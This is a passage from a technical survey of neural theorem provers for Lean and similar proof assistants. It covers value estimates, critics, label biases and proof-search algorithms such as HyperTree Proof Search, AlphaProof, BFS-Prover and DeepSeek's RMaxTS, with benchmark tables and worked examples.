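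ReProver proved 51.2% of the test theorems, against 47.6% for the same kind of model without retrieval and 29.0% for GPT-4, which had no special training for the task. The gain from retrieval is modest, but the system needed only five days of training on one GPU, and its code and data were public. Later work on value estimates used the system heavily.

Yang and colleagues also found that many earlier results were too optimistic. Library authors tend to write blocks of similar theorems with nearly identical proofs. If a random split puts one of these theorems in the training set and its neighbour in the test set, the model can copy the proof. PACT's main result comes from a random split. On 2,807 theorems added to the library after the data collection, PACT proved 37.1%. Even that comparison favours the model, because more of the newer theorems were trivial. The tactic `refl` alone proved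 11.6% of them but only 1.1% of the original test set.

A recorded tactic also comes without the author's reasons. *Lean-STaR* (2024) has a language model write a rationale for each recorded tactic after seeing it, then trains the prover to write one before every tactic. This prover scored 45.4% on miniF2F, compared with 43.0% for a model trained on its own successful proofs as state–tactic pairs without rationales. Whole-proof models can also learn from recorded states. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, for example, trained on proofs with the states inserted as comments.

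### Estimating the distance to a proof

A policy compares tactics within one state, but a search program must also decide which of many states to work on next. GPT-f's basic method multiplies the probabilities of all the tactics that led to a state and picks the state with the highest product. This favours states near the start of the proof. A state reached by three good tactics with a probability of 50% each scores 12.5%, so the program picks a state reached by one tactic with a probability of 20% first.

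Lean describes each goal state exactly but doesn't rank the states, so its report can't correct this preference. A value estimate ranks them, but it can be wrong. The final proof check doesn't depend on the estimate, so a bad estimate wastes effort without letting a false theorem through.

The simplest label for such an estimate is whether a search proved the goal. Polu and Sutskever ran GPT-f on its training theorems and marked every goal the search visited with P if the search proved it and N otherwise. The same language model then learned to predict the letter from the goal, with the usual loss for predicting text. When a tactic leaves several goals, the value is the product of their probabilities of P, since all of them need a proof.

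Gauthier (2021), in *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search*, added a similar estimate to TacticToe, a prover for the proof assistant HOL4. A small network reads a goal as a tree of operators and learns to separate proved goals from the rest. It classified 84.7% of test examples correctly, but 82% of all the examples were negative, so always answering "not proved" would have scored nearly as well.

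Yes-or-no labels treat a goal one step from completion like one that needs twenty. Polu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, therefore trained OpenAI's Lean prover to predict the size of the proof, from the theorem's name and the goal state. They sorted proof sizes into 11 buckets. Bucket 0 stands for goals that the search had not proved, bucket 1 for proofs of more than 20 steps, and buckets 2 to 10 for progressively shorter ones. The model predicts a bucket as if it were the next word, and the value is the average bucket, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

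v = (1/10) × Σ b × p(b)

If the model gives 50% to bucket 10, 30% to bucket 6 and 20% to bucket 0, the value is (5 + 1.8 + 0)/10 = 0.68.

The critic of InternLM2.5-StepProver, an open Lean prover, learns from comparisons instead. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, formed two kinds of pairs. Path pairs come from a single successful proof and rank the later state above the earlier one. The running example has five states, counting the finished one, and so gives up to ten such pairs. Sibling pairs rank a state on the successful path above the states that other tactics produced at the same point. If a search tried both `left` and `right`, the critic learns to put p above q. The critic reads one state and returns a number V. Training follows the method for reward models in chatbots, whose usual loss for a pair is

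−log σ(V(better) − V(worse))

where σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss is small when the critic ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained LeanProgress to predict the number of remaining steps directly. They used ReProver to search for proofs, kept the shortest one found for each theorem, and labelled each state in it with the number of steps left. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 80,000 proofs with a squared-error loss. The model takes the goal state as input and, in the version that performed better, the previous tactics too. The search ranks states by a weighted sum of the predicted steps (20%, fewer is better) and the policy's log-probabilities (80%).

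### How much the estimates help

Each of these estimates raised the number of theorems proved, by very different amounts:

| Prover | Test theorems | Without estimate | With estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f | Metamath library | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| TacticToe | HOL4 library | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| OpenAI's Lean prover | Lean library | 46.7% | 56.3% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | miniF2F | 59.4% | 65.9% |
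| ReProver with LeanProgress | Lean library | 41.4% | 45.2% |

GPT-f offers the cleanest comparison because both versions trained on the new proofs from two rounds of search, and only one also learned to predict P and N. The difference of four percentage points between them is therefore a fair measure of the estimate's contribution.

The largest gain, for OpenAI's Lean prover, overstates the benefit of the proof-size estimate, because the second model also trained on additional proof steps from its own searches. A version with P and N labels reached 55.6%, so the finer proof-size labels added only 0.7 points. On miniF2F's competition problems, where the training theorems had little relevance, the prover solved 28.5% in one attempt with the estimate and 28.4% without it, so what the estimate had learned from library theorems evidently didn't transfer.

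For InternLM2.5-StepProver, the higher figure comes from using the critic to guide half of the attempts and ordinary log-probability search for the other half. Some of the gain may come simply from using two search orders. Running TacticToe both with and without the estimate would likewise prove 9,051 theorems, more than the 8,913 proved with it or the 8,812 proved without it. The version with the estimate proved 239 theorems that the old one had missed, but lost 138 that the old one had proved.

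There is better evidence that the critic helps with long proofs. In Wu and colleagues' main run, proofs found by log-probability search averaged 1.66 steps, and those found with the critic averaged 4.44. They also used the critic to score the opening states of all unsolved problems, and continued with only the more promising half. However, they lacked a stable way to measure the critic's quality, which made the critic hard to improve.

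### Errors in the labels

The recorded labels are biased toward success. LeanProgress trained only on states from completed proofs, so it had no examples of dead ends. The state `hp : p ⊢ q` looks almost the same as `hp : p ⊢ p`, which has one step left, and training only on successes gives a model little signal to tell them apart. This may explain why the success rate fell from 41.4% with no estimate to 18.5% when George and colleagues ranked states by predicted steps alone.

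Short proofs dominate the data as well. The original collection had an average length of 2.47 steps. George and colleagues kept 1% of the proofs with up to five steps and all of those with more than 20, which raised the average to 10.1. The trained model predicted the exact number of steps for 75.8% of test states. The mean error across all test states was 3.15 steps, so the wrong predictions were off by about 13 steps on average. Such a predictor is usable as a minor term in the ranking, but a search that relies on it entirely will sometimes go badly wrong.

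The other systems use unproved goals as negative examples. But TacticToe and OpenAI's Lean prover take them only from searches that eventually succeeded, so these examples come only from theorems the prover could prove. In practice, provers spend much of their search time on problems they fail to solve. In Wu and colleagues' run, such problems took 98.5% of the processor time.

Taking negatives from failed searches creates a different error, because an unsolved goal may still be provable. All 15,948 HOL4 theorems in Gauthier's experiment have proofs in the library, yet the original TacticToe proved only 8,812 within its limit of 30 seconds each. Labelling every failure as unprovable would have been wrong 7,136 times on the opening goals alone. Restricting the data to successful searches reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Polu and colleagues acknowledge that their negatives may include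 provable goals that the search didn't get to.

Faulty tools add to these errors. Yang and colleagues found that an existing interface to Lean wrongly rejected 21.1% of correct proofs, which LeanDojo reduced to 1.4%. A negative label is certain only if there is a proof that the statement is false. Wu and colleagues searched for disproofs as well as proofs, and disproved 3,195 statements in a collection of machine-translated problems.

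Comparing sibling states requires a weaker assumption because it doesn't label any state unprovable, but the comparison can still be wrong. For example, when q is also a hypothesis, `right` works as well as `left`, yet a critic trained on a recorded proof that used `left` would still learn to rank the state after `right` lower.

Step counts have a systematic error of their own. If d(s) is the length of the shortest possible proof from the state after step k, then a recorded proof of n steps shows only that

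d(s) ≤ n − k

The opening state of the running example is labeled 4, but the one-line version proves it in one step. This gap matters in practice because more than a third of the proofs that PACT's models found were shorter than the human ones. Provers can tighten the labels by searching again and keeping the smallest step count. As Polu and colleagues repeated their training cycle, the average length of the proofs found for the training theorems fell from 4.8 to 4.0 steps, even though the prover was proving more of those theorems.

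The label also depends on which prover wrote the proof. LeanProgress had a mean error of 5.08 steps when given only the goal state, and 3.15 when also given the earlier tactics. The shortest proof from a state doesn't depend on how the prover got there, so the earlier tactics shouldn't help a perfect predictor of d(s). George and colleagues suggest that they reveal the proof's strategy. If so, the model is partly predicting how ReProver tends to continue, which is more useful for guiding ReProver than for guiding another prover.

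### Critics since 2025

Recent provers still combine a policy with a value estimate. AlphaProof's network has a separate output for the estimate, and QEDCartographer learns one for software proofs in Rocq. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover for olympiad-level problems that uses a single model for both jobs, with a marker in the prompt to switch between them. *LeanTree* (2025) simplifies the estimate's input by splitting a state into independent goals, so the critic evaluates only one goal at a time.

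A critic can still fail to learn anything useful from its input. In the master's thesis *Analysis of artificial neural networks for solving reasoning tasks*, Sadi (2026) added a critic to InternLM2.5-StepProver that estimated each state's value from the model's internal representation of it. The estimate was nearly 1.0 for every state, including hopeless ones. Sadi then replaced the representation with seven yes-or-no features, such as whether the goal contains an "or" or an equation. These features are the same for `hp : p ⊢ p` and `hp : p ⊢ q`, so no training could teach the new critic to distinguish them. The success rate rose from 45.7% to 51.9%, but the new system also had 240 seconds per theorem instead of 180 and sampled more varied tactics, so the features may account for little of the gain.

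Other successors apply the idea to units larger than a tactic. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), the value function takes an entire attempted proof and Lean's error messages as input, and is trained on pairs of attempts to predict which one is more promising to revise. The function then guides the next round of search, which supplies new pairs for retraining. This addresses the bias toward familiar paths, because the training data gradually comes to include attempts that a random search would rarely have reached.

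Some developers now prompt a general language model to act as the critic instead of training one on recorded labels. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) proposes replacing both the numerical score and the rule for choosing the next state with prompted models that reason about the direction of the proof. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026), a language model decides whether each proposed repair should replace the current best proof. Prompting a model avoids the errors in recorded step counts, but it doesn't give an exact measure of progress either.

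In *VERITAS* (2026), a critic scores Lean-verified partial proofs from 0 to 1, and the search discards any state the critic rates infeasible. A low score only postpones work on a state, since the search can return to it later. But discarding a provable state can make the prover miss the proof, even though Lean accepted every step that led there.

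## Searching over goal states

A prover can't try every possible proof. If the policy proposes six tactics at every goal state and the shortest proof has ten steps, there are 6¹⁰ sequences of that length, about 60 million. Proof search is the procedure for choosing which to try. It uses the policy to propose tactics, the value estimate to rank the options, and Lean to compute the result of each tactic.

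### Any tactic, every goal

To prove a goal, a prover needs only one tactic that works. But a tactic that leaves several goals works only if the prover can close all of them. Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, represent this as an AND/OR graph. A goal is an OR node, because any one of the options below it will do. An option that splits a goal into smaller ones is an AND node, because all the goals below it need proofs. For the running example, the graph is a small tree:

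```
p ∧ (p ∨ q)
└─ constructor            (needs both goals below)
   ├─ p
   │  └─ exact hp         (no goals left)
   └─ p ∨ q
      ├─ left             (needs the goal below)
      │  └─ p
      │     └─ exact hp   (no goals left)
      └─ right            (needs the goal below)
         └─ q             (dead end)
```

A complete proof is a part of this tree that contains the theorem, one tactic for each goal in it, and all the goals that those tactics leave. Here the tactics are `constructor`, `left` and the two uses of `exact hp`. The dead end under `right` doesn't invalidate the proof, since the proof doesn't need that branch.

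Treating goals separately saves a lot of work. Suppose a prover has found one proof of the first goal but keeps failing on the second. A search over complete lists of goals may look for other proofs of the first goal, although none of them could help with the second. A search over single goals keeps the proof it has and works only on the second goal. As the example with `?w` showed, this is safe only if the goals share no metavariables.

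### Best-first search

The simplest method ignores the AND nodes. It treats each goal state, with all its goals, as a single node, so a proof is a path from the theorem to an empty list of goals. Best-first search keeps a queue of the states it has reached. In each round it takes the state with the highest score, asks the policy for a few tactics and runs them. The search ends if a tactic finishes the proof. Otherwise, it adds any new states to the queue and drops the tactics that failed.

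The results depend heavily on the score. GPT-f's rule, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tactics so far, favours states near the start of the proof. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, describe a prover from ByteDance that corrects for the length of the path:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

L is the number of tactics that led to the state, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is GPT-f's rule. At α = 1 it is the average log-probability per tactic, so a long path has no disadvantage. The earlier comparison, between a state reached by three tactics at 50% each and a state reached by one tactic at 20%, comes out like this:

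| α | Three tactics at 50% | One tactic at 20% | State to expand next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.08 | −1.61 | the one after a single tactic |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.61 | the one after three tactics |
| 1 | −0.69 | −1.61 | the one after three tactics |

BFS-Prover searches without a value estimate. Its 7-billion-parameter policy learned partly from tactics that Lean had rejected. With α = 0.5, two tactics per state and 2,048 searches per problem, BFS-Prover proved 70.8% of the miniF2F test problems. Pooling the proofs from searches at all three settings of α raised this to 72.95%. InternLM2.5-StepProver and HunyuanProver, which both use critics, had reported 65.9% and 68.4%. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, whose RMaxTS search works on whole proofs, had reported 63.5%.

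Xin and colleagues conclude that large-scale theorem proving may not need value functions or more complicated search. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because the systems also differ in their base models and training data. BFS-Prover was trained on about 900,000 formal statements, which may explain its lead. When developers compared similar versions of a prover with and without a value estimate, the estimate usually helped. But BFS-Prover shows that best-first search can find long proofs if the policy is good enough. In samples from its training, the average proof grew from 10.2 tactics in an earlier round to 16.7 in a later one.

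Increasing the number of searches per problem from 64 to 2,048 raised the score from 65.0% to 70.8%, an average of only about 1.2 percentage points per doubling.

### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, built a search at Meta AI that works on goals individually. For every tactic t it has tried on a goal g, the program stores the number of visits, N(g,t), and the sum of the values those visits returned, W(g,t). It then repeats three steps:

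1. **Selection.** The program starts at the theorem and picks the tactic that looks best, weighing the policy's probabilities against the values from earlier visits. It then continues into all the goals that the tactic leaves, and picks a tactic for each of them. This gives a partial proof whose loose ends are goals that it hasn't worked on yet. Closing all of them would prove the theorem.
2. **Expansion.** At each loose end, the policy samples several tactics and the proof assistant runs them. The accepted ones add new goals to the graph.
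3. **Back-up.** A loose end gets the value 1 if one of its tactics solved it, 0 if all its tactics failed, and otherwise the critic's estimate of the chance that it can be proved. The program then works back up to the theorem, multiplying the values of the goals that each tactic left:

v(g) = v(g₁) × v(g₂) × … × v(gₙ)

It adds each result to W and 1 to N. The average, Q = W/N, guides the next selection.

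In a worked example from the paper, a tactic t₁ splits the theorem into two goals. The first depends on one solved goal and one that the critic scores at 0.1, so its value is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The second depends on a goal scored at 0.4. The theorem's value is therefore 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. An earlier visit to t₁ had returned 0.5, so its average drops to (0.5 + 0.04)/2 = 0.27, slightly below another tactic's average of 0.3.

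Multiplying is correct if the values are probabilities and the goals are independent, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity. In practice, a model tends to be able to prove either all of a group of similar goals or none of them. If two such goals each have a 50% chance of being proved and always succeed or fail together, the chance of proving both is 50%, but the product is 25%. Multiplying also gives a low value to a split into many easy goals, since ten goals at 0.9 multiply to 0.35.

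Giving a goal the value 0 is risky too. A 0 means only that every tactic in one sample failed, and another sample might contain a tactic that works. The program still removes the tactics that lead to such a goal, so an unlucky sample can eliminate a path to a proof.

Lample and colleagues also tested how much the critic contributes. On held-out Metamath theorems, the prover solved 57.4% with a critic and 52.2% without one, when every open goal was given a value of 0.5. In Equations, a simple environment for algebraic identities, the figures were 78.1% and 65.6%. The gain in Equations depended on the critic's training labels. The critic that reached 78.1% was trained on the search's own average value for unsolved goals that the search had visited often. When every unsolved goal was labeled 0 instead, the success rate fell to 63.1%, slightly worse than with no critic.

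The longest proof mentioned, of an identity for tan(3x) in Equations, has 117 steps. In Lean, the system solved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems within 64 attempts, compared with 36.6% for OpenAI's prover.

### AlphaProof's network

AlphaProof also separates independent goals, but it estimates the distance to a proof instead of the chance of finding one. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). Its 3-billion-parameter network has an encoder that reads the printed goal state and a decoder that writes six candidate tactics. A separate value head outputs a probability distribution over 64 bins, much as OpenAI's earlier prover did with 11.

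The value head predicts minus the number of tactics still needed. Each tactic carries a reward of −1, and the value is the sum of these rewards until the proof is complete. If a tactic leaves several independent goals, only the longest branch counts:

V = min(V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ)

The proof in the running example has four tactics, but its longest branch has three (`constructor`, `left`, `exact hp`), so its value is −3. Hubert and colleagues considered adding up all the branches, which would measure the total length of the proof, but chose the longest branch because it encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. The drawback is that the value ignores unnecessary tactics in the shorter branches.

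### AlphaProof's search

Each round of the search, called a simulation, follows one path down from the theorem. At a state s, the program picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c(s) × π(a|s)^(1/τ) × √(total visits to s's tactics) / (N(s,a) + 1)

The first term, Q, favours tactics that seem close to a proof. The second favours tactics that the search has rarely tried. π is the probability the policy assigns to the tactic, N(s,a) is the number of visits to the tactic, and c(s) grows slowly with the number of visits to the state. Hubert and colleagues list the constants in the paper's supplement, so readers can work out how the formula behaves.

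Q equals 0.99^(−V−1), where V is the estimated value of choosing that tactic. A tactic that finishes the proof has V = −1, so Q = 1. Q is 0.91 if the proof needs ten tactics, counting this one, and 0.75 if it needs thirty.

The policy's probabilities have very little effect in this formula because τ is 200. A tactic with a probability of 50% gets a weight of 0.997, and one with 1% gets 0.977. The policy therefore influences the search mainly through the six tactics it proposes.

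The search heavily penalizes tactics it hasn't tried yet, so it follows a promising line for a long way before branching out. To score an untried tactic, the program takes the network's value for the current state and subtracts 32. If the state is ten steps from a proof, an untried tactic counts as needing 42 steps, which gives Q = 0.66. A tried tactic that still looks ten steps away has Q = 0.91. If these estimates didn't change, the search would visit the first tactic between 80 and 90 times before trying a second one.

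When a path reaches a state for the first time, the policy proposes six tactics and Lean runs them. The program discards those that fail or contain `sorry`. If several tactics lead to the same state, it keeps the one with the best combined score for short length and fast running time. It then passes the network's value for the new state back up the path.

Six tactics may not include the right one, so AlphaProof uses progressive sampling, which requests six more for states that the search visits very often. The condition is

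n(s) ≤ 0.01 × N(s)^0.6

where n(s) is the number of batches so far and N(s) the number of visits. By this formula, a second batch comes after about 2,150 visits and a third after about 6,800. Many of the published results use 4,000 simulations per search. In such a search no state gets more than two batches, and only states on the most heavily used route get a second. If the first six tactics miss a step that the proof can't do without, the prover's best hope is often a fresh attempt.

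When a tactic leaves several independent goals, the program creates a separate state for each one and puts an AND node above them. At this node, the search chooses a goal instead of a tactic. It considers only unproved goals and replaces Q with 1 − Q, so the goal that looks furthest from a proof gets priority. A second term, as in the first formula, ensures that the easier goals also get some visits.

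Lample and colleagues compare this structure to a two-player game. The prover chooses a tactic, and an opponent replies with the hardest remaining goal. If the prover can answer every reply, it has a proof. Starting with the hardest goal also exposes a bad split before the search has spent much time on the easier ones.

AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any part of it until it finds a proof or a disproof or uses up its budget. It never has to commit to a tactic, unlike AlphaZero, the board-game program it is based on, which has to choose a move, wait for the opponent's reply and search again from the new position.

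### Unequal subgoals

The product rule and the longest-branch rule can rank the same tactics differently. Suppose tactic t leaves goals A and B, tactic u leaves goals C and D, and the estimates are these:

| Goal | Chance of a proof | Tactics still needed |
|---|---|---|
| A (from t) | 0.9 | 2 |
| B (from t) | 0.4 | 12 |
| C (from u) | 0.6 | 8 |
| D (from u) | 0.6 | 8 |

The total number of tactics gives a third ranking:

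| Rule | Tactic t | Tactic u | Better tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of chances (HyperTree Proof Search) | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | tie |
| Longest branch (AlphaProof) | 12 steps | 8 steps | u |
| Sum of all branches | 14 steps | 16 steps | t |

Counting the tactic itself, AlphaProof's Q is 0.99¹² = 0.89 for t and 0.99⁸ = 0.92 for u.

The rules also give different results when the search proves one of the goals. If it proves A, the product for t rises from 0.36 to 0.4, but AlphaProof's estimate stays at 12 steps because B is still open. If it proves B instead, the product rises to 0.9 and AlphaProof's estimate drops to 2 steps. AlphaProof's AND node therefore sends most visits to B, where 1 − Q is 0.10, compared with 0.01 for A. HyperTree Proof Search works on both goals every time it selects t.

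Focusing on B also helps to correct overestimates. If B needs only 3 steps, the wrong estimate makes t look bad, but any visit to t will probably go to B and start to correct the estimate. Underestimates take longer to find. If B is a dead end but the network estimates that it needs 1 step, the search will go to A first.

Jain and colleagues use the sum, but with predicted cost in dollars instead of steps. A split costs the total of its goals, and a goal costs as much as its cheapest option. The sum is a natural choice for someone who pays for every step. If many machines worked on the goals in parallel, the longest branch would better predict the waiting time.

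### AlphaProof's results by computation

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on formal-IMO, a set of 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that experts translated into Lean by hand. The set leaves out geometry, which Lean's library didn't support well enough at the time. The table shows the share of problems solved at each level of average computation per problem on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The last two rows add test-time training, in which the network trains further on variants of the target problem.

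| Computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 58.3% |

Search alone helped most in number theory, where 12 hours of search solved 23 percentage points more of the problems than 2 minutes did. In combinatorics it added only 2 points. Even 500 TPU-days, 360,000 times as much computation as 2 minutes, solved only about seven more of the 77 combinatorics problems. One likely reason is that AlphaProof practised on problems that a language model had translated into Lean, and that model translated combinatorics less reliably than algebra. In a test on 50 IMO problems, it translated 81% of the algebra problems correctly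 but only 33% of the combinatorics problems.

Over the whole set, increasing the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours added 10.5 points, again about 1.2 points per doubling. Training the network helped more. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations, and earlier versions couldn't match that even with far more search. That training took about 80,000 TPU-days, which the table doesn't include.

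On 189 held-out PutnamBench problems, AlphaProof's solve rate rose from 27.9% to 56.1% over the same range of computation. The best systems of 2026 solve the entire benchmark.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's IMO, whose problems nobody could have seen in advance. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three of them, two in algebra and one in number theory. Each took two to three days of test-time training, far longer than contestants are allowed. One of the three was Problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, which earned a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

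Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as all functions with a certain property. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

### Aristotle

A year later, Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, a gold-medal score. Its Lean prover solved four, and a separate geometry solver solved the fifth. *Aristotle* describes a search similar to AlphaProof's, with a model of more than 200 billion parameters. The search creates a separate state for each goal unless the goal contains a metavariable, and it works on the hardest goal first. Several other design choices differ from AlphaProof's.

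A single move can contain several tactics and comments in ordinary language, and the model can produce hidden reasoning before it writes a move. The model also reads the moves that led to the current state. In principle the state contains all the information needed, but Harmonic found that including the history made the model less likely to loop.

Aristotle estimates how much weight the policy gives a move by counting how often its samples produce the same result. Suppose the policy gives 30% probability to `exact hp`, 30% to `assumption`, which also closes the goal with `hp`, and 35% to a useless command. The useless command comes first if each tactic is ranked separately, but counting by result gives the two equivalent tactics a combined 60%.

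The search can also try to disprove a goal. At every state with a single goal, one available move is to switch to the goal's negation. If the search proves the negation, the state is a dead end and the search can abandon it. In the running example, the earlier counterexample with even numbers would rule out the state after `right`. Aristotle also found four false exercises in a Lean version of Terence Tao's analysis textbook and gave a counterexample for each.

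For hard problems, a language model writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas and translates them into Lean, and the search tries to prove them. If the theorem is still unproved, the model revises its plan based on which lemmas were proved. The successes at the IMO came from combining this planning with the tree search, so they don't show what the search could do alone. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes whole proofs and revises them, reached the same medal level at the same competition.

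The combined system has left longer projects unfinished. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a test in which Aristotle received the source text of two research papers and the theorems to formalize. On one paper it ran for more than 40 hours and produced 751 lines with two gaps, both at the deepest points of the argument. On the other it ran for more than 24 hours, and the main theorem was still a `sorry`. The test comes from the developers of a competing system, which completed both papers. But an earlier version of their system had also stalled, with 26 gaps.

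### Exact states and estimated values

Lean gives these searches an exact simulator, which planning programs in most other fields lack. A robot that plans thirty movements ahead has to predict the effect of each one, and its errors accumulate. When a prover tries thirty tactics in a row, Lean runs each one, so the last goal state is as reliable as the first. This lets AlphaProof keep one search tree for a whole attempt. There are small exceptions besides time limits. For example, Harmonic points out that the tactic `aesop` uses information from outside the visible goal, so it can behave differently in two states that look the same.

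Exact states also let a program detect, by comparing them, when two sequences of tactics reach the same state or when it is going in a circle, as with the repeated `rw [or_comm]`. AlphaProof treats two states as the same even if their hypotheses have different names or a different order. Aristotle requires the names to match, which is safer because later tactics may refer to hypotheses by name.

When states are merged, a prover has to prove a lemma only once even if two branches need it, but the product and sum back-up rules count it twice. Jain and colleagues note that finding the proof that takes the least work, with shared goals counted once, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. The longest-branch rule avoids the double counting because it never adds branches together.

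The value function has to estimate what the goal state doesn't show, above all whether a goal can be proved and how much work it will take. AlphaProof's value head learns this only from successful proofs and disproofs, because the training program discards failed attempts. It therefore gets no examples of goals that the search could neither prove nor disprove, which use up the most time. Aristotle's value function also trains on these goals if they are close to a successful proof and the search has already spent considerable effort on them.

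Jain and colleagues' results suggest that separating the goals can matter more than estimating them well. Their program, also called LEVER, works on lemmas instead of single tactics. They compared it with a NearAI agent that writes the whole proof in one long conversation. Both used the same language model and had a limit of $3 per problem. On 80 PutnamBench problems, LEVER solved 96.3% at an average cost of $0.95, and the NearAI agent solved 80.0% at $1.44. The comparison may favour LEVER somewhat, because Jain and colleagues chose the problems by their cost in an earlier NearAI run.

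They attribute the savings mainly to shorter contexts. LEVER gives each goal its own conversation, so the model reads 17.9 million tokens per problem, compared with 42.0 million for the NearAI agent. LEVER can also use its value estimates to reject a split before working on its goals. This happened on one problem from the 1972 Putnam exam, but such cases were rare.

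## Writing whole proofs and repairing them from the reported state

A model that writes a whole proof in one pass has to guess the goal states that Lean would report along the way. After `left` this is easy, since `left` always turns "A or B" into A. It is much harder after a tactic like `simp`, which simplifies the goal with thousands of library lemmas and leaves whatever those lemmas happen to produce. Here is an attempt that goes wrong in this way:

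```
theorem demo2 (x y : Nat) (h : x = y) : x + 0 = y * 1 := by
  simp
  rw [Nat.add_zero, Nat.mul_one]
  exact h
```

The `rw` line is meant to remove "+ 0" and "* 1", but `simp` has already removed both. The goal is now `x = y`, so `rw` has nothing to rewrite and Lean reports an error. The plan was fine, and `exact h` right after `simp` would have finished the proof. The attempt failed only because the model mispredicted the goal that `simp` would leave.

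Such errors compound, because every later line builds on the wrong state. A model that tracks the state correctly through 99% of tactics gets through 50 tactics without an error 61% of the time, and through 400 tactics about 2% of the time. The odds are better in real proofs, since an automated tactic often works on several versions of a goal. But automated tactics also make the next state harder to guess. DeepSeek's developers noticed that their first prover tended to string these tactics together in case one of them finished the proof.

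### Cutting the proof at the first error

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, describe a 7-billion-parameter open model that writes whole proofs but uses Lean's goal state when one fails. (BFS-Prover's lead author is a different Xin.) They call the method truncate-and-resume:

1. The model writes a complete proof from the theorem's statement.
2. Lean checks it. If Lean accepts the proof, the work is done.
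3. Otherwise, the program finds the first error and deletes everything from there on. Only accepted steps remain.
4. The program adds Lean's goal state at the cut as a comment.
5. The model reads the theorem, the surviving tactics and the comment, and writes the rest of the proof. Lean checks the result, and the cycle repeats.

In the example, the program keeps `simp` and gives the model this text to continue:

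```
theorem demo2 (x y : Nat) (h : x = y) : x + 0 = y * 1 := by
  simp
  /- tactic state:
  x y : Nat
  h : x = y
  ⊢ x = y -/
```

Lean ignores comments, so adding them doesn't change the proof. Given the goal, the model should easily find `exact h`. The method needs one check per attempt, whereas a step-by-step prover needs one per tactic.

The model first had to learn to use such comments. DeepSeek's researchers took generated proofs that Lean had accepted, recorded the state at each tactic and inserted it as a comment. In training, the prompt stops right after the words "tactic state:", and the model learns to produce everything that follows. Its main task is therefore to continue the proof from a given state, and its auxiliary task is to predict the state that Lean would report.

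During the search, Lean supplies the real state, so the model's prediction is unnecessary. Training the model to predict states may still help, because predicting them well requires knowing what each tactic does, and writing a proof in one pass requires the same knowledge. The ablations don't include a model trained without this auxiliary task, so the task's separate contribution is unknown.

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) makes this kind of prediction its main task. It presents specialized models that predict Lean's messages, and compares the predictions with the real messages and their positions in the source code. A model that predicted the messages reliably could screen many candidate proofs without running Lean on each one.

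A weakness of truncate-and-resume is that it cuts at the first error, which may come after the first mistake. In the running example, the attempt with `right` fails only at the next tactic, so the cut leaves `right` in place and the model has to continue from the unprovable goal `hp : p ⊢ q`. The prover must be able to go back further than the error, so it needs a way to decide where to resume.

### RMaxTS and the reward for new states

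DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 makes this decision with a tree search called RMaxTS, in which the nodes are goal states and the links between them are tactics. Since the model writes to the end of the proof every time, even a failed attempt can add a long chain of nodes, up to one for each tactic accepted before the error. When different tactics lead to the same state, the program stores them all at one node and picks one at random if it resumes there.

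Each round, the search starts at the theorem and walks down the tree. At every node it either moves to one of the states below or stops and has the model write a new continuation from there. It can therefore return to the goal "p or q", before the mistaken `right`, and get another continuation that may begin with `left`.

Choosing well is difficult because DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 has no value estimate. A finished proof would earn a reward of 1, but the search stops when it finds one, so until then every reward is 0 and all branches look equally bad. RMaxTS fills the gap with a reward for novelty:

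R = 1 if the attempt adds at least one new node to the tree, and 0 otherwise

The name comes from RMax, an older exploration algorithm that treats every unfamiliar state as offering the highest possible reward. The program credits R to each choice on the path to the node where the attempt began. As a result, it makes more attempts in parts of the tree where the model keeps reaching new states than in parts where it repeats itself. If one attempt closes the goal p with `exact hp` and the next does it with `assumption`, both arrive at the same state, so the second attempt gets no reward unless it reaches a new state later.

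The program picks the option with the highest score:

score = W/N + √(2 ln(N_all)/N)

N is the number of times the search has chosen the option, W is the sum of the rewards that followed, and N_all is the total number of choices at that node. The square root term is a standard bonus for options the search has rarely tried.

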